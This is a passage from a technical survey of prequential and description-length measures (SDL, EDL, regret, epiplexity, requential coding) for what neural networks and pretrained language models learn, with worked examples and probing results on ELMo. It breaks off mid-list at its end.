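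The table also helps explain why the study's best CIFAR-10 codelength, 31.9 kilobits, was so much shorter than the 45.3 kilobits Blier and Ollivier obtained with blocks. Without the added techniques, replay did no better than their result. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, however, replay took far fewer bits than an earlier block-wise result of 4.79 megabits with the same architecture, even without these techniques.

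### Choosing settings without looking ahead

A researcher may try several settings and report the shortest code, provided the message also specifies which setting the receiver should use. Specifying one of 15 combinations of settings takes 3.9 bits, which is negligible when the labels take thousands of bits but not when the labels for ten examples take 20 bits.

Early stopping needs more care because the receiver has to stop at the same point as the sender. The stopping rule can depend on labels already decoded, for example by holding back a tenth of them as a validation set. Voita and Titov used a separate development set of about 40,000 labels to decide when to lower the learning rate and when to stop training their standard probes. Strictly, the receiver would need those labels too. But the sender could transmit the decisions instead, at about one bit per epoch, so leaving them out of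 the codelength probably makes little difference to a code of 96 kilobits.

Prequential scores can also guide the choice of training settings when data is scarce. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2 models on 23 difficult reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. For each task, they tried three learning rates and five numbers of epochs and kept the combination that best predicted each next example. The alternative was a single combination for all tasks, which they chose with the help of test data.

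| Model size (parameters) | Test accuracy, one setting for all tasks | Test accuracy, setting chosen per task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 46.3% | 50.7% |
| 9 billion | 60.2% | 69.7% |
| 27 billion | 66.7% | 72.6% |

These figures are for about 150 training examples per task. With 30 examples the gains were only 1.7 to 2.9 points, and each accuracy had a margin of error of about 2 points. The study measured accuracy, not codelength, but a setting that predicts the next example better usually shortens the code too.

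Training in prequential order can also weaken the final model. With the same settings for all tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model reached 60.2% in prequential order and 68.1% with ordinary shuffled training. Choosing settings for each task closed the gap. A weaker final model affects any measure that subtracts its loss as a baseline.

### Example order and random variation

Donoway and colleagues prove that the expected codelength does not depend on the order of the examples if they are independent draws from one distribution. The total still varies between runs, with a standard deviation that grows in proportion to √n, so the relative uncertainty shrinks as the dataset grows. Suppose each label's codelength varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 bit. In the multiple-choice example, the total would then be 51 ± 10 bits for 100 labels and 276 ± 32 bits for 1,000 labels.

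Shuffling one dataset several times shows how much the codelength depends on the order of the examples and the random seed. In probing, Voita and Titov found that codelengths changed little across five seeds. But shuffling tends to understate the uncertainty, because it does not show how much the codelength would change with a different sample of the same behavior. Estimating that requires several separate samples. Donoway and colleagues recommend using the same order, or averaging over orders, when comparing codelengths across experiments.

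Order matters more when the examples are not independent. A dataset that runs from easy to hard can have a very different codelength from the same dataset in reverse. Duplicates shorten the code because only the first copy is new to the model. Bornschein and colleagues (2022) argue that this is a strength of the measure. If a collection contains three copies of every photograph, a classifier that only memorizes will do almost perfectly on a random test set, but its codelength will still include the full loss on the first copy of each photograph.

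### Switching between learners

A learner that eventually predicts best may predict badly at first, and its early losses stay in the total. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) calls this the catch-up phenomenon. In the paper's example, two models predict each character of Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, one from the previous character and the other from the previous two. The one-character model predicts better for about the first 100,000 characters and builds up a lead of about 40,000 bits. The two-character model predicts better from then on, but its total codelength stays higher until about character 310,000.

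Ordinary Bayesian averaging follows whichever model has the shorter total codelength so far. It therefore keeps predicting like the one-character model for 210,000 characters after the other model has become better, which wastes about 40,000 bits. Specifying the best point to switch would take only about 18 bits.

The switch distribution that van Erven and colleagues propose avoids the waste. It assigns prior weights π(s) to schedules s, each of which specifies which model to use and when to change, and averages their predictions:

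p(data) = Σₛ π(s) p(data | s).

The resulting code is at most −log₂ π(s) bits longer than the code for any schedule s, including the best one, which doesn't have to be known in advance. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of models times the number of observations. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) also reports that, when choosing between statistical models, a criterion based on switching settles on the correct model as the data grows, while its predictions stay within a factor of order log log n of the best achievable rate.

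Blier and Ollivier's switching code is a simpler version, which picks the best model for each block after seeing that block's data. Transmitting the choices adds little to the codelength. When they switched between copies of one network trained for different numbers of epochs, up to 10, the 13 choices took fewer than 50 bits.

Large networks sometimes predict better than smaller ones from the start. In the 2022 image experiments, which used calibration, a 101-layer network did so on ImageNet, and narrower networks did worse throughout CIFAR-100. Much of the catch-up problem may therefore come from poor calibration and regularization rather than size itself.

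For language models, another learner to switch to is in-context learning, which places earlier examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) compares it with fine-tuning by codelength and notes that one pass through a transformer gives the whole in-context learning curve. The 2025 Gemma-2 experiments by Bornschein and colleagues suggest that it would help to switch from in-context learning to fine-tuning as examples accumulate. With 30 examples, the 2-billion-parameter model had an average accuracy of 37.2% with in-context learning and 27.3% with fine-tuning. With about 150 examples, it had 37.6% with in-context learning and 50.7% with fine-tuning.

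Switching between models changes what the codelength describes. *Prequential MDL for Causal Structure Learning with Neural Networks* (2021) points out that Blier and Ollivier's estimate was for one particular switching pattern, not for a class of models. *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (2023) uses switching deliberately, so that a representation's score does not depend on a single choice of classifier. Switching needs more caution when the goal is to predict the results of fine-tuning, because a code that uses in-context learning for the first 50 labels partly measures in-context learning instead.

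### Which tokens count

The total codelength should normally leave out the inputs, as Yang and colleagues do, because they could easily outweigh the labels. A 100-token question at 3 bits per token takes 300 bits, while the answer might take one. The receiver already has the inputs, so the model may still train on them.

What the inputs contain can affect the codelength even when the bits needed to send them aren't counted. In one of the 2022 experiments, each image contained three handwritten digits in different colors, and the label depended only on the red one. The codelength over 100,000 examples was about 430 bits longer when networks received all three digits than when they received only the red one. Most of the difference arose in the first 2,000 examples, and final accuracy was nearly the same. A prompt full of irrelevant text might have a similar effect.

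Labels often contain formatting as well as an answer, and Donoway and colleagues use a simple model to show how this can mislead. At the start, the format costs F bits per example and the capability, meaning the content of the answer, costs C bits. Each cost falls in a straight line. The format cost reaches zero after a examples and the capability cost after b examples. Each cost forms a triangle under the learning curve, so the codelength once both are learned is

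L = (aF + bC) / 2.

Suppose that learning the format initially adds 20 bits per example and learning the capability adds 2, and that these fall linearly to zero over 10 and 1,000 examples respectively. The format then contributes 100 bits to the total codelength and the capability contributes 1,000. The format is a small part of the total, but it accounts for 100 of the roughly 120 bits needed to encode the first 10 examples.

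The distortion is worse for excess description length per example, which subtracts the final model's test loss from the average cost of a label. While the model is still learning both parts, this quantity is

(n/2) × (F/a + C/b).

The paper's appendix gives twice this value because it drops a term from the sum of the losses. The halved value matches the paper's own formula at the point where the model has learned everything. After the model has learned the format, the format part becomes aF/(2n), and the capability part changes in the same way after b examples.

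| Training examples | Format part (bits per example) | Capability part (bits per example) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.00 | 0.01 | 10.01 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 316 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The total falls between 10 and 316 examples, even though the capability part rises. Donoway and colleagues propose a falling total as a sign that fine-tuning is bringing out an ability the model already has. A researcher with 300 examples could therefore conclude that the model already had an ability that fine-tuning was in fact teaching it.

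They recommend scoring only the answer tokens, or teaching the format beforehand with instructions or a few examples in the prompt. Scoring only the answer can also mislead, because the receiver sees everything before the answer without it counting toward the codelength. If the label begins with a worked solution that ends in "7 × 8 = 56", a final answer of "56" takes almost no bits to encode, whether or not the model can multiply. If the behavior is a matter of form, such as always answering in French, the researcher needs to score the whole response.

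### Units and dataset size

Models divide text into tokens differently, so loss per token is not comparable between them. An answer with a codelength of 12 bits averages 3 bits per token if one model divides it into four tokens, and 2 if another divides it into six. Total bits for the same label text are comparable, as are bits per character or byte. Many tokenizers can also represent the same string in several ways. Scoring only the standard tokenization slightly overstates the codelength, because the string's full probability is the sum over all its tokenizations.

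The average codelength per example also depends on the size of the dataset. In the multiple-choice example, the average is 0.51 bits per label for the first 100 examples and 0.28 for all 1,000. The behavior is the same in both cases, so comparisons should use the same number of examples.

### What a reported codelength should state

*Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* defines the model in a prequential code as everything necessary to predict the next label, including the architecture, starting weights, optimizer and data augmentation. It adds that the length of this description should count when the learning methods are very different. For a pretrained language model, a reproducible report should state:

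- the exact pretrained checkpoint and which parameters training can change;
- the source, number and order of the examples, and any duplicates;
- the prompt and label format, the tokens scored, and whether the probabilities cover the whole vocabulary or only the permitted answers;
- the batch size or block boundaries, the code for the first labels, and whether training restarts from the pretrained weights at each block;
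- the optimizer, learning rate, amount of replay, stopping rule and calibration method;
- the number of settings tried, how the researchers chose among them, and any switching between learners;
- the total in bits, with its variation across seeds and separate samples.

Researchers should also publish the loss on each example in training order, so that others can recalculate the total for a smaller dataset or subtract a different baseline without retraining the model.

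## Separating the cost of learning from noise in the data

Labels can be partly random, and training can't make the random part predictable. In the opening section's example, where the answer is "yes" nine times in ten, even a model that assigns the correct probabilities averages 0.47 bits per label. A thousand labels therefore take about 469 bits and a million take about 469,000, even if the model has nothing to learn.

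Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, divide the expected prequential codelength into a part for noise and a part for learning. For n labels it is

n × H + KL(truth‖model₀) + KL(truth‖model₁) + … + KL(truth‖modelₙ₋₁).

Here H is the average entropy of a label given its input. KL(truth‖modelᵢ) is the average number of extra bits needed per label because the model's probabilities after i examples differ from the true ones. When H is above zero, the first term grows without limit as examples are added, and so does the raw codelength, as Whitney and colleagues point out. The raw codelength can also rank behaviors wrongly. A rule that takes 20 bits to learn, from labels with 0.47 bits of noise each, has a codelength of about 4,710 bits after 10,000 examples, so it would look more complex than a noise-free behavior that takes 2,000 bits to learn.

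### Four baselines

Researchers remove the noise by subtracting a baseline, and they have proposed four. Surplus description length (SDL) subtracts the best achievable loss, L*, for every label:

SDL = codelength − n × L*.

SDL with tolerance counts only the part of the learning curve above a chosen loss ε:

SDL(ε) = sum over all i of max(0, L(i) − ε).

Prequential regret subtracts the codelength of the same labels under the final model, which has already trained on them:

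regret = codelength − n × (final loss on the training labels).

Excess description length (EDL) subtracts the final model's loss on fresh test examples:

EDL = codelength − n × (final test loss).

These can give very different results for the same training run. In the opening section's multiple-choice example, the pretrained model needs about 276 bits to encode 1,000 labels and ends with a test loss of 0.20 bits. Suppose the best achievable loss is 0.15 bits and the final model's loss on its training labels is 0.05 bits.

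| Measure | Baseline (bits per label) | Result (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw codelength | 0 | 276 |
| Prequential regret | 0.05 | 226 |
| SDL | 0.15 | 126 |
| EDL | 0.20 | 76 |
| SDL with tolerance | 0.50 | 7 |

The last figure is small because the model reaches a loss of 0.5 bits after about 40 examples, and nothing after that point counts.

L* has two definitions. Whitney and colleagues use the entropy of the label given the input, while Donoway and colleagues use the lowest expected loss the network can achieve with any weights. The two differ for the digits of π, which have zero entropy given their positions. If L* is the entropy, the SDL of a network that never finds the pattern grows by 3.3 bits with every digit, even though the network learns nothing. Nobody knows L* exactly under either definition, and with 10,000 examples an error of 0.01 bits in L* changes SDL by 100 bits.

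A tolerance avoids this problem if the learner can reach it. For research benchmarks, Whitney and colleagues recommend training a large model on the full dataset, without the pretrained representation, and using its validation loss as ε. In an application, researchers can base ε on the performance the system needs. If the data run out before the learning curve reaches ε, they can report only a lower bound.

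The main practical advantage of EDL is that it needs only a training log and a test set. However, calculating it multiplies any error in the test loss by n, the number of training examples. If the loss varies between questions with a standard deviation of 1 bit, a test set of 500 questions gives the average to within about 0.045 bits. With 1,000 training examples, this becomes an uncertainty of about 45 bits in an EDL of 76 bits.

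The test examples also have to come from the same distribution as the training examples. If a model trains only on a rare kind of input, its EDL over the whole test distribution would be strongly negative by Donoway and colleagues' definition, although they conclude that it is small. Suppose the rare inputs make up 1% of the test distribution, and learning their rule takes 20 bits and lowers the loss on them by 1 bit per label. After 1,000 such examples, the test loss is still 0.99 bits higher than the loss on the rare inputs, so EDL is 20 − 990 = −970 bits.

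Regret and EDL differ only in which of the final model's losses they subtract, so

regret = EDL + n × (final test loss − final training loss).

The difference in brackets is the generalization gap, which measures how much better the model does on examples it has trained on. In the table, the gap of 0.15 bits accounts for 150 of the 226 bits of regret.

### A network that memorizes 1,000 random labels

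Suppose the labels are 1,000 fair coin flips, unrelated to the inputs. On the first pass, the network can do no better than give each label a probability of one half, so the codelength is 1,000 bits. The network then trains for many more epochs, until it gives every training label a probability close to one.

The training labels now take almost no bits under the final model, so regret is close to 1,000 bits. If the network still gives each answer a probability of one half on new inputs, its test loss is 1 bit and EDL is zero. SDL is also zero, since no model can achieve a loss below 1 bit.

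Regret and EDL measure different things here. Anyone who has the inputs and the final weights can recover all 1,000 coin flips, so the weights must hold about 1,000 bits of information about this dataset. None of that information helps with new examples, so zero is the useful value for measuring the complexity of a behavior.

Memorization often makes a network overconfident on new inputs as well. If it gives one of the two answers a probability of 0.9 and is right half the time, its test loss is about 1.74 bits per example, and EDL is about 1,000 − 1,740 = −740 bits. Donoway and colleagues state that expected EDL is zero for random labels, but their proof uses their theorem that expected EDL is never negative. That theorem assumes that no training step raises the expected loss on new examples. They acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that memorization can break this assumption.

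EDL can also be positive for random labels. A pretrained language model may at first give much of its probability to replies other than "yes" and "no", or it may strongly favor one of them. During training it learns that the two answers are equally common, which lowers its test loss, and EDL includes the extra bits needed to encode the labels while it learns this. Donoway and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the model starts close to the uniform distribution. Without that assumption, a positive EDL on shuffled labels estimates how much the model had to learn about the format and frequency of the answers.

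### EDL per example is a lower bound on improvement

Dividing expected EDL by n gives a simple quantity:

EDL/n = average loss during the first pass − final loss.

The total improvement is the starting loss minus the final loss. If the expected loss never rises during training, the average loss can't be higher than the starting loss, so EDL/n can't be larger than the total improvement.

The decomposition that Donoway and colleagues prove makes this result a lower bound on the improvement, although they introduce it as an upper bound. They write the total improvement as EDL/n plus the difference between the starting loss and the average loss, and this difference is never negative under their assumption. In the multiple-choice example, EDL/n is 0.076 bits while the loss falls by 1.30 bits, about 17 times as much. The bound is loose because the model improves early and spends most of the run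 close to its final loss. Its average loss is therefore also close to its final loss, so EDL can be small even when the improvement is large.

### When the learning curve follows a power law

The loss of a neural network often falls roughly as a power of the number of examples. Suppose label i costs on average

L* + c × i^−α bits, with 0 < α < 1.

The constant c sets the size of the learnable part of the loss, and α sets how quickly it falls. SDL adds up the learnable part over n labels, and for large n the sum is approximately

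SDL ≈ c × n^(1−α) / (1 − α).

This grows without limit, so subtracting the noise does not always leave a finite number. SDL with the entropy as its baseline is bounded only if the loss approaches L* fast enough, which for a power law requires α above 1, although Whitney and colleagues describe it as bounded. SDL with a tolerance above L* is finite for any α.

For a single pass through the data, the final test loss is about L* + c × n^−α. EDL subtracts this from every label instead of L*, which removes a further n × c × n^−α = c × n^(1−α) bits:

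EDL ≈ c × n^(1−α) / (1 − α) − c × n^(1−α) = α × SDL.

The ratio of EDL to SDL therefore tends to α, not to 1. With α = 1/2 and c = 1 bit, the exact sums are as follows.

| Examples | SDL (bits) | EDL (bits) | Gap (bits) | Gap per example (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.6 | 8.6 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 198.5 | 98.5 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,998.5 | 998.5 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

Donoway and colleagues say that EDL converges to SDL as the dataset grows. They prove only that the gap per example vanishes, assuming that the final loss approaches L*. The total gap can still grow forever, as it does in the table. The per-example result is also weak, because SDL/n and EDL/n both tend to zero under the same assumption. They suggest that the final loss of a simple parametric model approaches L* at a rate of up to 1/√n, which would allow the total gap to grow in proportion to √n.

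SDL and EDL do converge when learning finishes quickly enough. In another of the paper's examples, a task consists of 1,000 separate facts, and a question about a fact takes 10 extra bits until the model has seen that fact once. After 100 examples, SDL is about 952 bits and EDL is only 47, because the final model still lacks most of the facts. After 10,000 examples, the model has almost certainly seen every fact, and both measures are close to 10,000 bits. For classical statistical models with d parameters, the ratio of the two measures tends to 1 but their difference does not shrink to zero, because SDL grows as (d/2) log₂ n while EDL remains lower by a constant of about 0.72 bits per parameter.

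Extra epochs can bring EDL closer to SDL by lowering the final test loss. If they reduce the remaining learnable loss to a fraction r of its single-pass value, the ratio EDL/SDL tends to 1 − r(1 − α). With α = 1/2, halving the remaining loss raises the ratio from 0.5 to 0.75.

The choice between these baselines can change which behavior looks more complex. For example, one behavior might have c = 1 and α = 0.5, and another c = 0.1 and α = 0.2. After 10,000 examples, both have an SDL of about 198 bits, but the first has an EDL of 99 bits and the second 40. The model learns the second behavior more slowly, so more of the final test loss on that behavior is still learnable, and EDL treats that part as noise. Researchers who compare behaviors by EDL should therefore plot it against n instead of reporting a single total.

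### Regret and the information in the weights

Regret may help measure how much information a model's weights hold, although it is a poor measure of what the model learns about a behavior. Blier and Ollivier argued informally that the prequential code contains a description of the trained network, since the receiver ends up with its weights. Yang and colleagues set out to make this argument precise.

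If we keep the training inputs fixed, repeatedly draw new labels for them from the true distribution, and train a network on each set, the final weights θ follow some distribution T(θ). An ideal code for that distribution describes the weights in −log₂ T(θ) bits. Yang and colleagues prove that when training is deterministic, the expected regret is at least the average of this description length. When training is random, the lower bound becomes the mutual information between the labels and the weights, which excludes the bits that record only the random choices made in training.

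The theorem assumes that the final model gives the training labels at least as much probability as an observer who knows the inputs and the model's weights would. This observer also knows the distribution of possible labels, and works out how likely each sequence of labels is to have produced those weights. Yang and colleagues expect the assumption to hold when the network fits its labels closely and many label sequences lead to the same weights, and to fail when the network underfits or memorizes strongly.

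The assumption almost never holds exactly. Suppose two label sequences are equally likely and both lead to the same weights, and no others do. The observer gives each sequence a probability of one half. Under the assumption, the network must give each at least one half, and since its probabilities sum to one, it must give each exactly one half. By the same reasoning, the assumption can hold only when the network's probabilities equal the observer's.

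The theorem's conclusion holds under a more realistic assumption. It follows from the definitions that

expected regret = description length + SDL − mismatch,

where SDL uses the entropy of the labels as its baseline, and the mismatch is the average KL divergence from the observer's probabilities to the network's. The mismatch can't be larger than the final model's expected total loss on the training labels. Regret is therefore at least as large as the description length whenever that total loss is smaller than SDL, which is likely for a network that had a real pattern to learn and fits its training labels almost perfectly.

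This description length measures how much of the randomness in the labels the weights have stored, not the complexity of the behavior. For the 1,000 memorized coin flips, it is about 1,000 bits. If the inputs fully determine the labels, drawing new labels gives the same ones again, so the description length is zero no matter how hard the behavior is to learn. The cost of learning the behavior is in the SDL term.

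Yang and colleagues also derive bounds on test error from the expected regret, but these bounds allow the network to get every test label wrong, however small the regret. To apply an existing theorem, they add the bits needed to specify how the examples are split into training and test sets. Those bits alone are enough to describe a rule that is right on every training example and wrong on every test example.

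Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on subsets of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, varying the depth, batch size, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), random seed and subset. Among networks with a training accuracy above 85%, regret had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the generalization gap, whether they measured the gap in loss or in classification error. A direct estimate of the information in the weights had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08. On CIFAR-100, the correlations between regret and the gap were also above 0.9 across 99 networks. Three of those networks had negative regret. All three were small, with very strong weight decay and a training accuracy below 25%.

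Part of the correlation with the gap in loss is built in, because regret per example is EDL per example plus that gap. The correlation would be perfect if EDL per example were the same for every network. The result for classification error is better evidence, although error and loss usually rise together. Regret is also more practical than EDL here because it requires no test set. All the networks were image classifiers, and Yang and colleagues leave language models to future work.

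### Epiplexity and learners with limited computing power

The digits of π show that entropy can be the wrong baseline for a learner with limited computing power. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, replace it with a baseline that depends on how much computation is available. They consider every program that can calculate the probability of the data, and generate samples, within a time limit T. For each program they add its length in bits to the expected codelength of the data under its probabilities. They then choose the program P* with the smallest total:

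P* minimizes |P| + E[−log₂ P(data)].

The length of the program P* is the epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity") of the data. The expected codelength of the data under P* is the time-bounded entropy. Together they form a two-part code, in which P* describes the patterns and the second part covers everything that looks random to a learner with this much computing power.

A pseudorandom generator shows how time-bounded entropy differs from ordinary entropy. It expands a short random seed into a much longer string, so the string's entropy is at most the length of the seed. But no program that runs in a reasonable time can tell the string from coin flips. Finzi and colleagues prove that the string's time-bounded entropy is almost its full length, while its epiplexity is close to a small constant.

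Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and estimate epiplexity as the area under the loss curve above the final loss. As written, their formula subtracts the final model's codelength for the training data, which makes it prequential regret. But in most of their experiments, each example appears only once in training and they measure the final loss on unseen data, so their reported numbers are close to EDL. They also search for the model size and amount of training that give the shortest two-part code for each computing budget, which ordinary EDL measurements don't do.

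They describe the area as a heuristic, for two reasons. First, it is the difference between two codelengths, each of which is only an upper bound on the true complexity, so it is not a bound in either direction. Second, the argument for subtracting them relies on an identity from algorithmic information theory that fails when programs have a time limit.

One of their experiments uses cellular automata, in which a fixed rule repeatedly updates a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. Each new value depends only on the cell and its two neighbors. Language models had to predict the state of 64 cells after 48 updates, given the starting state. Under every rule, the inputs fully determine the labels, so the labels have zero entropy given the inputs.

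| Rule | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | falls quickly, then levels off | low | low |
| 30 | does not fall | high | low |
| 54 | falls slowly and steadily | medium | high |

Rule 30 would have a very large SDL if entropy were the baseline, because every bit of the models' loss on it would count as a cost of learning. When the final loss is the baseline, the measured value is near zero, which is consistent with the models having learned nothing about the rule. The final loss is therefore the better baseline for describing what a particular model has learned, although it leaves out what the model would learn from more data.

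These measurements start from random weights. Epiplexity also has a conditional form, in which the program receives another string as input. If that string were a pretrained model, the conditional epiplexity of a set of labels would measure the structure that the model lacks. Finzi and colleagues mention this possibility but don't pursue it.

### Requential coding

A prequential code can overstate what a model learns even after the noise is subtracted. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 when the true frequency is 0.9. Each label then takes, on average, 0.53 bits more than its entropy. If one training step raises the model's probability only to 0.52, the next label takes nearly as many extra bits, although the model has barely changed. Qiu and colleagues argue that a good description of the model should use bits only for the small change at each step.

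Their method, requential coding, describes a "student" model by transmitting choices among examples that the student itself generates. A stronger "teacher" model, which usually trains on real data, makes the choices. Each step works as follows:

1. The sender and receiver have identical copies of the student and a shared random seed. They can therefore generate the same numbered list of candidate batches from the student.
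2. The sender picks a candidate, using a rule that makes the result equivalent to a random sample from the teacher.
3. The sender transmits the candidate's number.
4. Both train their copies of the student on that batch.

The receiver needs neither the teacher nor the real data. The expected length of the message at each step is at most

KL(teacher‖student) + 2 log₂(1 + KL(teacher‖student)) + 5.21 bits.

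With large batches, the first term dominates. If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.52 and the student gives it 0.5, each label adds only about 0.001 bits to this term. If both give it 0.9, the labels add nothing, whereas a prequential code would still need 0.47 bits per label. Random labels also add nothing, for the same reason, as long as the teacher has not memorized them. The code can be shorter than a prequential code because the receiver recovers only a student trained on similar examples, not the original dataset.

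Qiu and colleagues tested the method on transformers with 100 million parameters, each trained on 2 billion tokens of text or images. The requential codelength per token was one to two orders of magnitude below the prequential codelength. The prequential code was longer than the uncompressed 32-bit weights, so it was useless as a description of the model. The area between the loss curve and the final loss was smaller, but still well above the requential codelength.

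Another comparison used datasets of 5 billion tokens each. Prequential coding gave similar codelengths for random strings, images and text, because entropy made up most of each total. Requential coding gave very short codes for random strings and simple repeating strings, a longer code for images and the longest for text, as a measure of learnable structure should.

The area above the final loss may still be good enough for ranking datasets. Finzi and colleagues found that it was typically several times larger than the requential codelength, but the two correlated well, especially among datasets of a similar kind. They recommend the area for rough comparisons, because requential coding took 2 to 10 times as long to run.

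Requential coding describes the student, not the teacher, so a researcher who wants to describe an existing model has to train a student to imitate it. Finding a suitable student sample to encode the teacher's data takes a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the KL divergence between teacher and student, so in practice researchers sample directly from the teacher and calculate how long the messages would have been. The total codelength also never decreases, even if the student forgets what it learned from earlier batches.

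A researcher could measure a behavior relative to a pretrained model by starting both the student and the teacher from the pretrained weights and having them generate only labels. The overhead would matter much more than in pretraining. At about 5 bits per step, 100 training steps would add roughly 500 bits, far more than the 76 bits of EDL in the multiple-choice example. The researcher could report only the sum of the KL terms, but that sum would no longer be the length of a message that anyone could send.

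## Codelengths of linguistic labels in probing studies

Much of the evidence on how codelength behaves with pretrained models comes from probing. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the vector that a frozen language model computes for the word. Researchers used to treat a probe's accuracy as a measure of how well the model represents the property, but probes turned out to be nearly as accurate when the model could not have learned the property.

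### Random networks and random labels

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) trained probes on recurrent networks, including one with random weights. The random network's accuracy came within 3 percentage points of the best trained network's on part-of-speech tags, and within 8 on supertags, a set of 1,327 finer labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbors. With only 1% of the probe's training data, the random network did worse than every trained network and worse than a baseline that gives each word its most common tag. Zhang and Bowman proposed that a probe with plenty of data memorizes which tags go with which neighboring words. In support, they found that probes identified neighboring words better from the random network's vectors than from any trained network's.

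*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) directly tested how well probes can memorize. A control task gives each distinct word a random tag that stays the same in every sentence. Pretraining can't have taught the model these tags, so the probe has to memorize them. On vectors from ELMo, an early language model, a probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% accuracy on real part-of-speech tags and 92.8% on random ones. A linear probe reached 97.2% and 71.2%.

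Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity and recommend probes that score highly on it. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences also helped with part-of-speech tags. Dropout, the most popular way to regularize probes, did not reliably help. These remedies require the researcher to pick a probe size or an amount of data by hand, whereas codelength includes the losses at every amount of data.

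### Real and random tags in ELMo

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment in 2020, this time measuring codelength. They used Hewitt and Liang's data and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. ELMo's layer 0 represents each word without its context, and layers 1 and 2 add information from the rest of the sentence.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Codelength, real tags (kilobits) | Codelength, random tags (kilobits) |
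|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

A uniform code for the roughly 950,000 labels would take about 5,200 kilobits. In layer 0, the probe predicted the random tags more accurately than the real ones, but the random tags took 75% more bits to encode. The probe has to get some of the real tags for "love" wrong because the word has the same layer 0 vector whether it is a noun or a verb. Its random tag is always the same, so the probe can eventually predict random tags more accurately, but it needs more data to learn them.

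Part of the gap in codelength comes from the labels rather than from ELMo. A learner has to learn random tags one word at a time, because one word's tag gives no information about another's. If the text has 40,000 distinct words and a random tag takes 4 bits, even a learner that recognizes every word perfectly needs 160 kilobits. Real tags follow patterns, such as common word endings, so they are simpler under almost any representation. Comparisons between layers on the same labels therefore reveal more about ELMo. From layer 0 to layer 2, the code for random tags grew from 302 to 717 kilobits, probably because a word's identity is harder to extract from a vector that also describes its context. The code for real tags was shortest at layer 1.

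Voita and Titov also split each codelength into a data cost and a model cost. The data cost is the final probe's loss on all the labels, and the model cost is the rest, which the previous section called prequential regret. The model cost was much larger for random tags than for real ones. Variational codes were 6 to 15% shorter than the online codes, but they ranked the layers in the same order and gave a similar split. Variational training also removes hidden units that the probe doesn't need. In the probe for layer 1, it left 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers with real tags, and 272 and 260 with random ones.

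To check whether the results depended on the probe, Voita and Titov tried ten versions, with one or two hidden layers and between 50 and 1,000 units in each. In layer 0, all but the two narrowest probes were more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. Codelength was shorter for the real tags every time.

They describe codelength as stable across probe settings. This holds for its rankings and for the real tags, whose layer 0 codelengths ranged only from 163 to 173 kilobits. Codelengths for the random tags ranged from 275 to 438 kilobits, with the narrowest probes needing the most bits, so the size of the gap between real and random tags depends heavily on the probe.

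Codelength separated layers 1 and 2 better than accuracy did. The probe was more accurate on layer 1 with one random seed (97.48% to 97.31%) and on layer 2 with another (97.48% to 97.38%). The codelengths, about 96 kilobits for layer 1 and about 115 for layer 2, stayed well apart across all five seeds.

### Trained and randomized models on seven tasks

Voita and Titov then compared ELMo with a copy whose weights above layer 0 were all random. This experiment used other datasets and a different probe, so its part-of-speech codelengths can't be compared with those above. The table gives error rates instead of accuracies, and all but one of its columns are for layer 1.

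| Task | Error rate, trained | Error rate, randomized | Codelength, layer 0 (kilobits) | Codelength, trained (kilobits) | Codelength, randomized (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 2.2% | 4.3% | 462 | 192 | 294 |
| Phrase types | 13.6% | 22.4% | 1,149 | 570 | 1,081 |
| Grammatical dependencies | 6.0% | 9.7% | 175 | 74 | 106 |
| Named entities | 5.0% | 6.5% | 40 | 27 | 35 |
| Semantic roles | 8.1% | 15.6% | 381 | 212 | 365 |
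| Coreference | 7.1% | 9.3% | 60 | 51 | 65 |
| Relations between entities | 24.8% | 30.9% | 15.9 | 8.8 | 11.8 |

Codelength was longer for the randomized model on every task, as expected, but error rates distinguished the two models about as well. For parts of speech, the randomized model made almost twice as many errors, while its codelength was only 53% longer. The two accuracies, 95.7% and 97.8%, look close mainly because both are near 100%. The control tasks are better evidence in favor of codelength, because on those tasks codelength reversed the ranking that accuracy gave.

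The randomized layers still carried useful context. For parts of speech, they shortened the layer 0 code by 168 kilobits, while the trained layers shortened it by 270 kilobits. Voita and Titov state that the gain from context was at least twice as large for the trained model. This is true of their compression score, the length of a uniform code divided by the codelength, but for three of the seven tasks it is not true of the number of bits saved.

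### Does a probe measure the model or the language?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the idea that probes measure how much a representation "knows". Their argument has three steps:

1. A model such as BERT almost never gives two different sentences exactly the same vectors, so some function can recover the sentence from the vectors.
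2. Processing data can't add information about a label, and it loses none if the processing is reversible.
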